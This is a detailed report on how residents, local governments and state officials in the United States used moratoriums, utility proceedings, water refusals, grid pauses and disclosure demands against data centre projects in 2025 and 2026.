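These restrictions differ in length and legal effect more than their labels suggest. Santa Fe County set a deadline for writing rules and could allow data centres under those rules from early 2028. Independence County's moratorium will last more than four years, so it is close to a ban for a developer looking for a site now. A moratorium that long would be illegal in California, which limits interim ordinances to two years. Jefferson's resolution states the council's opposition to data centres but doesn't appear to prohibit any.

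In September, a Kentucky county became the first in the state to ban data centre construction permanently. Data Center Watch lists the county among the governments that acted before developers applied. Under a permanent ban, officials have no deadline for writing new rules, and residents don't have to campaign again when a pause expires. But the ban also rules out small or well-designed data centres that residents might have accepted.

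Acting early, as New Brunswick, New Jersey, did, makes a vested-rights claim unlikely. Officials who act early also give up no specific tax revenue or jobs, which probably makes the vote easier.

The effect of these measures is hard to judge because there was no project for them to stop. Independence County might never have attracted a data centre anyway, given its water supply. The evidence of an effect is stronger in Superior, because Google was already interested in land next door, but it had not asked to build in Superior.

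### New York and Maine

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. New York was the first state to put one into effect, through an order by Governor Kathy Hochul rather than the bill its legislature had passed. Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* incorrectly reported that Hochul had signed the bill.

The terms of New York's bill come from its official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026). Two articles by law firms describe the order: Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) and Casper's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (2026) cover Maine.

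| | New York's bill | New York's order | Maine's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed 4 June 2026; still unsigned in early December | In force since 14 July 2026 | Vetoed 24 April 2026 |
| What it pauses | All approvals by the state environmental agency for data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more | The agency's discretionary approvals for data centres of 50 MW or more | Large-scale data centre projects |
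| Length | One year | Until the state completes an environmental review | 18 months |
| Main exemptions | Projects already under construction; changes to existing permits and renewals | Applications that were complete by 14 July; sites mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | None for a project at a former mill in Jay |

#### Why only one took effect

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the moratorium bill because it didn't exempt a development at the former Androscoggin Mill in the town of Jay. She said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill with that exemption. The project, she said, had "strong local support from its host community and region". The veto also left every other data centre in Maine free to proceed.

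Hochul also disliked the bill that reached her. In May, she told reporters she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). The legislature passed the bill in June, and she announced her own pause in July. Her office considered the bill complex and in need of more work, whereas an order could take effect immediately, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

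Neither governor accepted the legislature's version, but Hochul was able to set her own terms for a pause. The bill probably forced her to take a position, because she would otherwise have had to sign or veto a popular measure a few months before an election. She later made the pause central to her re-election campaign. She said that New York's 30 pending applications had helped convince her. The state had not yet attracted the largest hyperscale data centres, so a pause carried less political risk there than it would have in Virginia or Texas.

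#### What New York's order leaves out

The order is narrower than most headlines implied. Towns can still approve rezonings and site plans, because the order does not affect local permits. Projects that need only routine state approvals, such as coverage under an existing general permit, can also go ahead. Davis Polk advised clients to consider whether they could redesign a project to use less than 50 MW. The order would not have covered Monterey Park's data centre, at 49.5 MW.

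The bill would close some of these gaps. Its threshold of 20 MW would "capture pretty much every data center development", a lawyer told the property news site Bisnow in *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk*. The bill would also pause routine approvals and create permanent rules, including a public hearing in the host community at least three months before the state issues a permit, and separate electricity and water rates for large data centres. Supporters were still campaigning for the bill in December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*. The permanent rules help explain why, and they may matter more than the pause.

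The order could prove stricter than the bill in one respect. Its pause lasts until the state finishes its environmental review, and Davis Wright Tremaine found no deadline for that, although news reports usually call it a one-year pause. The bill's pause would end after one year, but its environmental report could take 18 months, so large projects could get permits again before the state had published the study meant to guide its decisions.

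The order's legal basis is also less certain. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far a governor can suspend permits without legislation and whether some developers have vested rights. If a court ruled against Hochul, the legislature's bill would be a more secure replacement.

### How many places have acted

The best recent national figure, from McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), is that more than 100 local governments had enacted "outright bans or restrictions" as of August. The law firm's count covers all kinds of restrictions, so the number of moratoriums alone must be lower. It could give equal weight to a permanent ban, a 45-day pause and a new noise limit.

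McGuireWoods also estimates that these measures blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. That is hard to reconcile with the $130 billion reported for the first quarter of 2026 by Data Center Watch, even though it counts all local opposition. The count of governments is more useful than the dollar figure.

The other available count covers only California. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns for moratoriums, found at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans there between June and October. The count includes measures that officials had only proposed, so it does not show how many California cities have a pause in force.

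The Rockefeller Institute had identified 15 states with moratorium proposals by early June, including Maine and New York, and McGuireWoods counted "at least 15" in August. Most of the proposals were only bills. Georgia's bill would prohibit local governments from permitting any data centre until December 2028, but by June it had only been introduced.

### Whether moratoriums stop projects

Monterey Park is the clearest case of a named project that ended after a moratorium, though the developer also faced a permanent ban there. Relae's third-quarter figures have a category for zoning bans but none for moratoriums. Carbon Direct's July study lists moratoriums as a reason both for projects stalling and for developers withdrawing.

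The approaching vote explains Deltona's withdrawal in Citrus County, Florida, better than the moratorium does. Developers can defeat or avoid a moratorium. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its pause after a developer sued, and ECO TIP West is asking a court to exempt its project from the one in Chatham County, North Carolina. Both counties adopted their moratoriums after a developer had invested in a site, when a moratorium is most useful to residents but also most likely to be challenged in court.

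New York will be a larger test. Its proposed projects include a 500 MW data centre in Genesee County, a 300 MW one in Onondaga County, and a former coal plant in Cayuga County that could grow from 138 MW to 400 MW. All are above the order's threshold, but the order stops them only if they still need a discretionary state permit and had not completed the application by 14 July. Developers can still seek local approval during the pause, and projects that get it could be ready to resume when the state lifts the order.

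It is harder to show that a moratorium has moved a project elsewhere, because developers rarely announce which sites they rejected. A company looking for land does have an obvious reason to avoid a county with a pause, and Superior and Harpersville, Alabama, both acted because developers were interested in neighbouring communities. The industrial cities near Monterey Park were recruiting data centres, but HMC StratCap did not say it would take its project to one of them.

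A moratorium helps residents most when officials use it to write new rules, as Seattle's council can do now. One proposal there, from the developer Digital Realty, would need a new six-storey building downtown. If the moratorium expires without new rules, developers can return to the same permit process, as HMC StratCap did in Monterey Park after 2024.

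## Utility, power and water decisions

A data centre with the right zoning still needs electricity and, with most cooling systems, water. A utility normally supplies both, but a state regulator, city council or grid operator may have to approve part of the arrangement. By early December 2026, none of the year's main utility cases in Iowa had stopped a data centre outright. Texas paused new grid connections, which delayed projects without rejecting them. Tucson, Arizona, refused to supply water to a data centre in 2025, and the developer looked for a way to build without the city's water.

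News reports and campaign leaflets often run together three kinds of decision that have quite different effects:

| Decision | What it changes | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a water agreement, power contract or new power plant | Removes one source of supply | Find another supplier or change the cooling system |
| Making the data centre pay its own grid costs | Changes who pays | Build, at a higher price |
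| Pausing or slowing grid connections | Delays the power | Wait, or generate power on site |

### How residents take part in a utility proceeding

Procedures differ between states, but Iowa's are fairly typical and unusually well explained. Anyone can file a written comment in a case, and it becomes part of the record. But commenting does not make someone a party, as the Iowa Utilities Commission's *How to Participate in Dockets* points out. A person or group has to intervene to become one.

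Intervenors can do much more than commenters. According to an Iowa Utilities Commission guide for people without lawyers, they can put written questions to the utility before the hearing, file their own testimony, cross-examine witnesses and submit legal arguments afterwards. They can also ask the commission to reconsider its decision or challenge it in court. But they have to meet every deadline, answer the other side's questions and follow the standards of conduct that apply to attorneys.

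The hearing resembles a trial. Witnesses file their main testimony in writing beforehand, so most of the hearing is cross-examination. An expert who can show that a utility overestimated demand is therefore more useful than a large crowd of residents. Private conversations with the commissioners are illegal in these cases, so residents can't lobby them individually as Boehlke's group did with town board members in Wisconsin. The governor appoints Iowa's commissioners, while voters elect them in Georgia, Louisiana and Arizona.

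When a utility wants to build a power plant in Iowa, the site's zoning authority and nearby landowners have a right to intervene. The Iowa Utilities Commission's *Location and Construction of Electric Power Generating Facilities* (2026) gives landowners this right if their property is within a mile of the generators or 1,000 feet of the site boundary. Anyone else needs the commission's permission, which it can refuse.

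The rules also require the utility to hold a public meeting at least 30 days before it applies. The commission then has 45 days to check that the application is complete, and the hearing must start 90 to 150 days after the commission accepts it. The hearing can therefore start up to about six and a half months after the application, or later if the utility has to correct its paperwork. Other cases take a similar time. Alliant Energy, one of Iowa's main electricity companies, asked in July 2025 for approval of the financial terms for up to 1,000 MW of wind power, and the Iowa Utilities Commission (2026) issued its order just over eight months later.

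In a certificate case, the commission decides whether the utility may build a plant, and in a rate case, how much customers pay. It can also settle in advance how a utility will recover the cost of a new plant from customers, sometimes in the certificate case. The commission does not decide in any of these cases whether a data centre should exist.

### The gas plant near Fairfax, Iowa

Alliant wants to build the Morgan Valley Energy Center, a 720 MW gas plant, on 160 acres of farmland in Linn County, about two and a half miles from Fairfax. It first chose a site on the other side of Fairfax but "deprioritized" it in October 2025 after objections from airport leaders and some residents, according to the Corridor Business Journal's *Alliant seeks IUC decision on Linn County natural gas power plant*.

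Opposition to the new site grew quickly. More than 250 people came to the commission's public meeting on 23 March, according to Homegrown Iowan's *Alliant's proposed gas-fired power plant meets blowback in Linn County* (2026). A new group called Save Morgan Valley collected more than 1,000 signatures, and the case file had over 200 filings by the time Alliant applied for rezoning in July, the Corridor Business Journal reported in *Alliant Energy files rezoning application for proposed Morgan Valley Energy Center*. Fairfax, nearby Atkins and neighbouring Benton County all petitioned to intervene, probably because they have no zoning authority over the site.

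The two sides disagree about whom the plant is for. "We all know that it's for the data centers," said Abe Kellison of Save Morgan Valley. Alliant says the plant would serve customers in general and has no specific buyer for its power. But company officials have said they chose Linn County partly because of rising demand from data centres under construction in Cedar Rapids.

Linn County had prepared for the application by adopting an ordinance in March that requires gas plants to be at least 2.25 miles from residential zones in towns and 1,000 feet from individual homes. The ordinance also requires a host community agreement, a contract that sets out what the company will pay or do for the county, before the county approves any rezoning. On 20 October the county supervisors rejected Alliant's rezoning request.

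For most of the data centres that local governments refused in 2026, a vote like that ended the application. In this case the state can overrule it. Stein (2026), in *KXEL Morning News for Thu. Oct. 22, 2026*, reported that the county would send its reasons to the commission, which has the final say and weighs three things:

- whether the plant would provide reliable power
- whether Alliant can build and run it as proposed
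- whether it fits reasonable land, air and water policies

The county's refusal is most relevant to the last of these. But Alliant says it designed the plant to meet the county's own zoning standards. If so, the commission may give those standards more weight than the vote.

KXEL's *Iowa Utilities Commission Meets in CR on Morgan Valley Project* (2026) reported that the commission's hearing began in Cedar Rapids on 7 December and could last four days. Alliant had wanted a decision by December, but the parties may still file written arguments after the hearing. The plant also needs an air permit. Alliant expects the technical review to finish in early 2027, followed by a public comment period. *As Data Centers Move In, Iowa Residents Fight Plans* (Beamer, 2026) described the plant's future as in doubt, which seems fair. Residents have at least made approval harder to get.

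They have had much less effect on the data centres. QTS, a data centre company, and Google were already building in Cedar Rapids when the supervisors voted, and Google had proposed another site near Palo. Ten days after the vote, Alliant's finance chief said the company expected to sign contracts for about 1 GW of additional data centre demand within six months (Sahay and Singh, 2026, *Alliant targets 1 GW of new data-center contracts in six months*). That is more than Morgan Valley could generate at full power, so Alliant must also be counting on other sources. The US Department of Energy could lend Alliant $5.1 billion for gas plants, pipelines or batteries in Iowa and Wisconsin (Billingham, 2026, *Alliant Energy gets $5.1B federal loan*).

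Blocking the plant might still slow later data centres if Alliant can't replace the power in time. But Alliant could look for another site, as it did after objections to its first one near Fairfax.

### Other Iowa cases in 2026

Alliant also wants to build a gas plant called Riverhawk in Cerro Gordo County, in northern Iowa. Iowa's Office of Consumer Advocate, a division of the state justice department that represents utility customers, asked the commission to demand more information and hold a hearing. The Times Republican's *Consumer Advocate calls for proof that Alliant gas plant is cost effective* (2026) reported the request in September. The office's involvement helps residents because it has lawyers and experts that few volunteer groups can afford. But its job is to protect customers from unnecessary costs, so it may well accept a plant that neighbours oppose if Alliant shows it is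 good value.

| Case | Who took part | Stage reached in 2026 | Effect on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Valley gas plant | Alliant; Fairfax, Atkins and Benton County petitioned to join | County refused rezoning on 20 October; state hearing began on 7 December | QTS and Google were already building |
| Riverhawk gas plant | Alliant; Office of Consumer Advocate | Advocate asked for more evidence and a hearing in September | At most a delay to new power supply |
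| Alliant wind power, up to 1,000 MW | Alliant; Office of Consumer Advocate; large power users; environmental groups | Commission issued its order on 11 March | No decision on any data centre |

Household customers can also take part in rate cases. MidAmerican Energy, another large Iowa utility, proposed a rate increase in 2026, and the Iowa Utilities Commission scheduled four meetings in September where customers could comment, including one online (*IUC issues order approving customer notices*, 2026). A rate case is the right place to argue about bills, but it comes too late to oppose a data centre that the utility has already agreed to supply.

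### Project Blue and Tucson's water

Tucson's 2025 decision on Project Blue is the main precedent for using water to fight a data centre. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted to build on 290 acres just outside the city, which it needed to buy from Pima County. It also needed water from the city's utility, Tucson Water, and the city would have to annex the site before supplying it.

According to Vivek Bharathan of the No Desert Data Center Coalition, in Convergence's *Organizers vs. Big Data*, residents heard about the project in June 2025, shortly before the county supervisors voted on the sale of the public land. Company representatives spoke at length at the meeting, while each resident had two minutes. The supervisors approved the sale 3–2.

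The coalition then concentrated on the city council. Members talked to people at protests and other events that were already taking place. Bharathan said that it took 15 to 30 seconds to persuade most people that a data centre in the desert was a bad idea. Members also attended the developer's information sessions and "got loud". In August, after a seven-week campaign, the council voted unanimously against annexation.

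The council's refusal changed the project's design but did not end it. Within weeks, Beale was seeking a deal with Tucson Electric Power, a private utility, to build on the same site with air cooling, which would use more electricity but avoid the need for the city's cooling water. The land was still outside the city, so the council had no vote on the new plan. By refusing, the city had probably lost its best chance to bargain over the details.

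The new design was better for people mainly worried about water but worse for people worried about electricity bills. Bharathan said data centres accounted for 94% of the growth in energy use in Phoenix, and that Arizona's utility regulator kept granting the rate increases power companies asked for. Those are an opponent's claims, but a data centre that uses more power does give the utility more reason to expand.

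The coalition then used its win to campaign for a city water ordinance that would restrict data centres. Angelantonio Enriquez Breault, another member, explained the approach at the launch of a policy toolkit, according to the AI Now Institute's *North Star Interventions* (2025). Such an ordinance could prevent a future developer from relying on a single favourable council vote, but it would do little about a data centre that no longer planned to use city water. In May 2026 people were still protesting near Project Blue's construction site.

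#### Water agreements in other places

Many cities, like Tucson, can withhold water from a data centre. Rogers and colleagues report that data centres in Georgia typically buy water from a municipal utility instead of taking it directly from a river or well, and that they could need up to a quarter of a community's supply. They suggest limiting use during droughts and charging the largest users more per gallon. Both measures would encourage efficient cooling, but a rich company could accept either and build anyway. A city that wants to keep a data centre out has to refuse the water, and Project Blue suggests that refusal works best where air cooling is impractical or the developer can't get enough power for it.

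Residents who wait for the zoning hearing may also find that the city has already agreed to supply the water. Alliant had a signed agreement with Cedar Rapids to supply water to the Morgan Valley plant before it applied to Linn County for rezoning. The plant would use up to 203.5 gallons a minute in summer, or about 293,000 gallons a day at that rate around the clock.

### The Texas pause on grid connections

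On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to connect to the Texas grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The Public Utility Commission, which regulates utilities, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main grid, were to carry out the audit. They had to stop approving data centre connections until it was complete (Webb 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*).

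The pause applied only to grid connections, although DCD's headline, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*, refers to permits. It did not give Texas counties the power to refuse a data centre, and a developer with its own power plant might not need a connection at all. Rogers and colleagues say that some developers already build gas plants on site while they wait for the grid, and a long pause would give others a reason to do the same, which could leave neighbours with a power plant as well as a data centre.

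Abbott set no end date, but ERCOT expected to finish by December, which would mean a pause of about four months. The audit covers up to 300 projects, mostly data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). The research firm BNEF estimated that it could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*), or an average of at most about $300,000 per megawatt. At that rate, the delay would add less than 10% to the cost of a project like the one San Marcos refused, which was about 380 MW and had an announced cost of $1.5 billion. That could put a struggling developer out of business, but most developers could absorb it.

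#### Why Abbott acted

Grid limits best explain why there is an audit. Developers and other large users had asked to connect an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). If all of it ran around the clock, it would use as much electricity as nearly 400 million American homes, far more homes than the country has. Most of those projects can't be serious, and ERCOT needs to know which ones are before it plans new lines and power plants. It had already planned to audit several data centres, and Abbott's order changed the schedule and added requirements.

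Grid limits don't fully explain the order, though. *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers* (Kite and Rowe, 2026) reports that the audit also covers water use. ERCOT doesn't need that information to keep the power supply reliable, but water was one of the main complaints from residents in places such as San Marcos and Henderson County. Opponents had also protested at the state Capitol a week before the order. Local pressure therefore probably influenced the audit's scope, even if the state would have held some kind of audit anyway.

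The election is a plausible reason for the timing. Abbott, who was seeking another term, issued the order exactly three months before polling day. A pause let him respond to rural voters without banning an industry he had welcomed. But the size of the queue was a good reason to act that summer even without an election, so the timing alone doesn't show that he acted for political reasons.

Within a week of the order, a growing group of operators, including Skybox Datacenters and Mara, had committed to Abbott's standards for data centres, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026). This suggests that they saw the pause as a set of conditions and expected to connect once they had met them.

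### Whether "pay your own way" rules protect residents

Opponents of data centres disagree about whether to demand fairer electricity rates. In *Iowa's electricity future*, Martin-Schramm (2026) argues that data centres should pay the full cost they cause and contribute fairly to the shared system. Iowa Business for Clean Energy, a campaign group, wants regulators and politicians to stop utilities from using data centre demand to justify new facilities and then charging everyone for them. The group accused Alliant of using "loopholes" and "secret" rate agreements (Times Republican, *Clean energy group calls for more public scrutiny of data center energy*, 2026).

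Other organisers think this asks for too little. The AI Now Institute's *Energy x Data Centers* (2026) was an online session with organisers from Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere on why it is "not enough" for the industry to pay its fair share. The disagreement resembles the one over a national moratorium, where the Sierra Club prefers stricter standards to a halt.

The case for cost rules is strongest where residents are unlikely to stop construction, because a regulator can change rates even when no local official can refuse the project. Bills affect all of a utility's customers, including those who live far from any data centre. Strict rules might also discourage speculative projects, since a developer without a tenant will be reluctant to promise years of payments for a substation it may never use.

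The case against such rules is that they can let a company settle an objection by paying. Higher bills are one of the few complaints that conservatives and progressives share. Once a company agrees to cover its costs, officials can say they have dealt with the problem, although the noise, the gas turbines and the loss of farmland remain. The richest technology companies can easily afford the payments. Texas offers some evidence for both sides. Diode Ventures said it couldn't meet Abbott's standards and left Henderson County, but several operators quickly accepted them, which may have helped their projects go ahead.

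A rule that data centres must cover their own costs is hard to apply unless the regulator can tell which costs they caused. The cost of a new power line to a single campus is easy to assign, but the cost of the Morgan Valley plant is harder because Alliant says the plant is for its customers in general. If the commission agrees, households could help pay for the plant even under such a rule. Kellison's claim about whom the plant is for is therefore also about who should pay for it. Secret rate agreements add to the difficulty because outsiders can't check what a data centre is paying.

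Even payments meant to help local people can end up on their utility bills. Linn County charges $112,000 to consider the Morgan Valley rezoning, and Alliant said it would expect to recover that from customers. It also said it would reject any host community agreement that limited its ability to seek such recovery. The fee is small for a company of Alliant's size, but annual payments under a host community agreement could be much larger. The agreement for restarting the nearby Duane Arnold nuclear plant started at $1.9 million a year.

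Morgan Valley would not open until 2030, and gas plants usually run for decades. If a data centre closes early or uses much less power than planned, the remaining customers may have to pay for what the utility built. A good rule would require long contracts, minimum payments and a deposit in case the company fails, because a fair price for the electricity used would not by itself cover most of this risk.

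The two demands don't have to conflict. A group can oppose a rezoning at the county while an ally asks the regulator for strict rates, which will still matter if the county approves the project. The main risk is offering the deal too early, because officials who hear opponents negotiating over costs may reasonably conclude that the opponents would accept the data centre at the right price.

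## Demands for disclosure

Many groups start by demanding documents, because residents can't contest a data centre they haven't heard of and find it hard to argue about a tax deal whose terms officials have promised to keep private. In 2026 disclosure brought people to hearings and gave some of them grounds to sue, but there is little evidence that disclosure alone ended a project.

### What developers and officials keep secret

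The company's name is often one of the last things residents learn. Type Investigations (2026) reported that the public in north-west Louisiana did not know that Amazon was coming or that it planned a data centre until the governor announced a $12 billion project in February 2026. Route Fifty (2025) reported that in Hermantown, Minnesota, power and water use were still secret when the proposal reached the permitting stage. Tax terms can be secret too. Public Record Media, a Minnesota open-government group, describes months of private talks with Google that included a subsidy package.

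A code name, such as Hermantown's "Project Loon", keeps a project's purpose out of official documents. A shell company with a generic name can file the application, and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids officials who know more from discussing the project. An NDA that officials in Rosemount, Minnesota, signed in 2022 covered the company's name and the existence of both the project and the agreement itself.

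Non-disclosure agreements seem to be normal practice. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) cites the sociologist Eric Bonds, who found them in at least 25 of 31 data centre projects in Virginia. A Wisconsin Watch investigation published by WPR found them in four of the state's seven major projects. *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that records requests in Pennsylvania uncovered at least eight agreements.

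Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) can be so vague that officials don't know what they have agreed to hide. Amazon's agreement with Pennsylvania's economic development secretary covers anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential". Craig High, a supervisor in Anthony Township, refused to sign an NDA and told Huangpu that officials who sign "can get sued on either side", either for breaking the agreement or for withholding public information.

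Developers give practical reasons for secrecy. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said that land prices can change when competitors learn about a site. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer Applied Digital, said that plans for a campus can count as inside information at a listed company, so an NDA stops officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. Uptime Institute (2026) adds that secrecy can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies, or make locations compete against each other.

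None of these reasons obviously applies to an environmental study. But in Boyce, Louisiana, where Applied Digital is building a 300 MW campus, officials and company representatives told residents that a study had found negligible impact but said they would not publish it.

### How residents find out

In November 2025, Rogers and colleagues held a half-day workshop in Atlanta with local leaders, residents and specialists in water, energy and planning. They reported that people in Georgia often hear of a data centre only when a zoning notice appears or a journalist finds an application under a generic company name. Developers have also filed the same proposal in several municipalities at once to see which would approve it fastest or offer the largest incentives. This suggests that residents of one town may need to check what the next town is considering, although the workshop can't show how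 often this happens.

State open-records laws let anyone request government documents, and signing a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) doesn't exempt officials from them. Larry Padora, who chairs the county board in Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, signed an NDA after the county's lawyer said those laws made it unenforceable. He still didn't reveal that Amazon was the data centre's user until the company's role became public, so the agreement had much the same effect as an enforceable one.

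The Star Tribune found that the city of Hermantown turned away residents' questions while its leaders discussed the data centre in private. The newspaper's *Northeastern Minnesota mystery project identified as data center* (2025) reported that a records request eventually produced a consultant's letter describing a "large data center complex". The city had been calling the project a "communication services facility".

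Records can also show how officials respond to opposition. In one email among nearly 5,000 pages of records from Farmington, another Minnesota city, an employee of the developer Tract offered to draft talking points for a city official, according to the Star Tribune's *Emails show Farmington leaders tried to ‘offset the opposition’*.

Requests for documents can take longer than a project's approval. Before suing the city of Pine Island, Minnesota, the environmental group MCEA asked it for all documents on a data centre called Project Skyway, according to an order by the Minnesota District Court (2026). When a judge halted construction in May 2026, MCEA said it still hadn't received everything, MPR News (2026) reported. MCEA didn't need all the documents to win the pause, because its lawsuit challenged the city's environmental review. It lost a similar case in Lakeville, where the review named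 no project. MCEA suspected that a data centre was planned, but the city said nobody had identified a project or a user.

Residents can also bring complaints under open-meetings laws, which require public bodies to let people attend when they discuss public business. In Salem Township, Pennsylvania, eight people sued without a lawyer, saying the planning commission had locked some people out of a meeting on data centre zoning. *Residents win Sunshine Act case in data center hotbed* (Turner, 2026) reported that a judge ruled in August that the commission had broken the law. The ruling voided the meeting, but the plaintiffs said the judge then refused to stop the commission from holding another. The ruling gave them a second chance to attend, but the zoning change could still go ahead.

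Opposition in Hermantown grew after someone leaked recordings of senior officials mocking the data centre's opponents, according to MPR News' *Google launches a charm offensive in 2 Minnesota towns* (2026).

### What happened after the information came out

Faulty public notice gave opponents legal grounds to overturn the rezoning for the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia. About 400 people spoke at a 27-hour hearing in December 2023, and the county approved the project anyway, according to Bisnow's *Judge Throws Out Zoning Approval For 2,100-Acre Northern Virginia Data Center Project*. The American Battlefield Trust and other opponents sued in January 2024.

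On 31 March 2026, Virginia's Court of Appeals affirmed a lower court's ruling in favour of opponents of a data centre rezoning in Prince William County (Boleman, *Prince William County data center rezoning is void ab initio*, 2026). By May, Compass Datacenters had abandoned its campus of more than 800 acres, while QTS was still in court trying to save a similar one next door (Bloomberg Government, *Giant Data Center Project in Virginia Upended by Clerical Error*, 2026).

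The lawsuit blocked the project, or at least the Compass half of it, after 400 speakers had failed to do so. The opponents won because of a fault in how the county had advertised the hearing, not because they had uncovered a secret. Hundreds of people had attended the hearing despite that fault.

Officials in DeForest, Wisconsin, worked privately for months on a proposed $12 billion data centre before announcing it. Residents then built the campaign that Tricia Boehlke described, and the project had ended by April 2026. In Monterey Park, California, hundreds of people filled city hall within weeks of learning about a project. Residents in both places could organise only once they knew about the projects, but their numbers and officials' power to reject the projects probably mattered more than any particular document.

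Cases in which new information changed officials' votes are harder to find. In Montour County, Pennsylvania, Talen Energy asked the Anthony Township supervisors to sign an NDA before a meeting. High refused, never met the company and learned months later that it was planning a data centre. County officials have since voted repeatedly against rezoning the land. Huangpu reports fierce local resistance, but quotes no county official citing the secrecy as a reason for the votes. The plan would have become public anyway, because the county had to vote on the rezoning.

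The records released in Festus, Missouri, were far more damaging, but the project survived. The city council had unanimously annexed and rezoned land for a $6 billion data centre in November 2025. In December, in response to residents' requests, the city released emails indicating that officials had been talking to the developer, CRG, since at least August, and that council members had met in small groups to avoid a quorum, the number at which a meeting must be public. Leader Publications' *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project* gives the full timeline.

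In one text, an official doubted that the annexation sign would attract much interest, because drivers passing at highway speed wouldn't have time to read it. NPR Illinois' *Data center opposition group sues Missouri city and proposed developer* (2026) reported that opponents then sued, alleging that the small meetings broke the state's open-meetings law.

Residents filled a school gym before the council's next big vote, on 30 March. Two members who had supported earlier steps voted no, but the development agreement passed 6–2. One of the candidates who defeated sitting members a week later cited a released record in which officials called opponents "uneducated", NPR Illinois reported in *After data center support, voters in a Missouri town oust incumbent council* (2026). In September the council still approved work towards a better water system for the project, Carbery reported in *City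 Council OKs engineering work tied to data center development*. The emails had come out a few weeks after the rezoning, which was the decision the council had been most free to refuse.

Opponents of Google's data centre in Hermantown had public records, leaked recordings and a year to organise. The council still unanimously approved Google's development agreement on 30 October 2026, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026). Google had by then dropped one of its four buildings and a request for up to $80 million in tax breaks. These disclosures may have helped residents win those concessions. Three lawsuits are still pending.

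### Whether secrecy causes opposition

Secrecy makes people angry. At a town hall in Boyce in June, residents booed the refusal to publish the environmental study, and some shouted, "They signed an NDA!" In Carbon Direct's study, Gutierrez also identified process and transparency as the opponents' main argument.

Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 Reddit posts about data centres and used a language model to identify those opposing the centres and explain each choice. Software then grouped 243 opposing posts by the similarity of those explanations.

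| Group of opposing posts | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resource consumption and scarcity | 104 | 42.8% |
| Community resistance and secrecy | 83 | 34.2% |
| Political opposition to data centres | 31 | 12.8% |
| Political and corporate accountability | 20 | 8.2% |
| Not grouped | 5 | 2.1% |

The 34.2% group covers contested approvals and strain on the grid as well as secrecy, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of opponents object to secrecy. The group's ten leading words include "power", "planning" and "tax" but nothing like "secret" or "NDA". Its sample post, from the Canadian province of New Brunswick, is a complaint that the government was courting a 400 MW data centre while warning of power shortages, which is at least as much about electricity as about secrecy. The researchers also told the model to count news of a rejected data centre as opposition, which could have enlarged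 a group about community resistance.

Some of the Reddit posts that Koyama and colleagues studied show how secrecy can add to other complaints. One of the most popular stories was about a Wyoming data centre that would use five times as much power as the state's residents, "but no one knows who is using it". However, Reddit users don't represent the towns where developers want to build, and the posts end in January 2026, before most of the year's disputes. Koyama and colleagues also didn't compare the posts with what happened to any project.

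Secrecy is too common to explain alone which projects fail. If about 80% of Virginia's projects involve an NDA, many data centres that get built must involve one too. In Wisconsin, Meta is building in Beaver Dam, where officials signed an NDA, while the DeForest project ended even though it had no NDA.

### Limits on NDAs and reporting laws

States have started to respond, mostly with bills.

| State | Measure | Status |
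|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Governor's ban on data centre NDAs by agencies under his control | Announced August 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Tax exemption only for data centres that pledge not to use NDAs | Passed the House 171–31; in a Senate committee in August 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Ban on public agencies signing NDAs with data centre developers | In a Senate committee in August 2026 |
| Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky, Ohio | Bans on NDAs for data centres | Introduced |
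| Georgia | Energy, water and community impact disclosures before permit or tax-incentive applications, for sites of at least 30 MW | In committee in late 2025 |
| Iowa | Water-use reporting (House File 2447) | Enacted |
| California | Data centre reporting (Assembly Bill 1577) | Enacted |

The Pennsylvania governor's ban on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) doesn't cover townships and counties, which make most zoning decisions. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wants states to go further by fining officials who sign prohibited NDAs and making them report any they have already signed. Microsoft said in March that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, the first big technology company to do so, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*.

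Limits on NDAs let officials talk about a proposal while they are still negotiating it. Reporting laws reveal how much water or power a data centre uses, but that may be of little help to residents trying to find out who has an option to buy the farm next door. Koyama and colleagues argue that current policy has begun to address resource use and costs but neglects how officials approve sites.

In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have required data centres to report their water use because its economic impact was unclear, and the Data Center Coalition argued that it could have exposed trade secrets, according to KVCR News' *Data centers face backlash across California as residents demand more transparency* (2026). The coalition also complained that such bills single out data centres among large water users, LAist reported. In 2026 the state passed a group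 of transparency laws.

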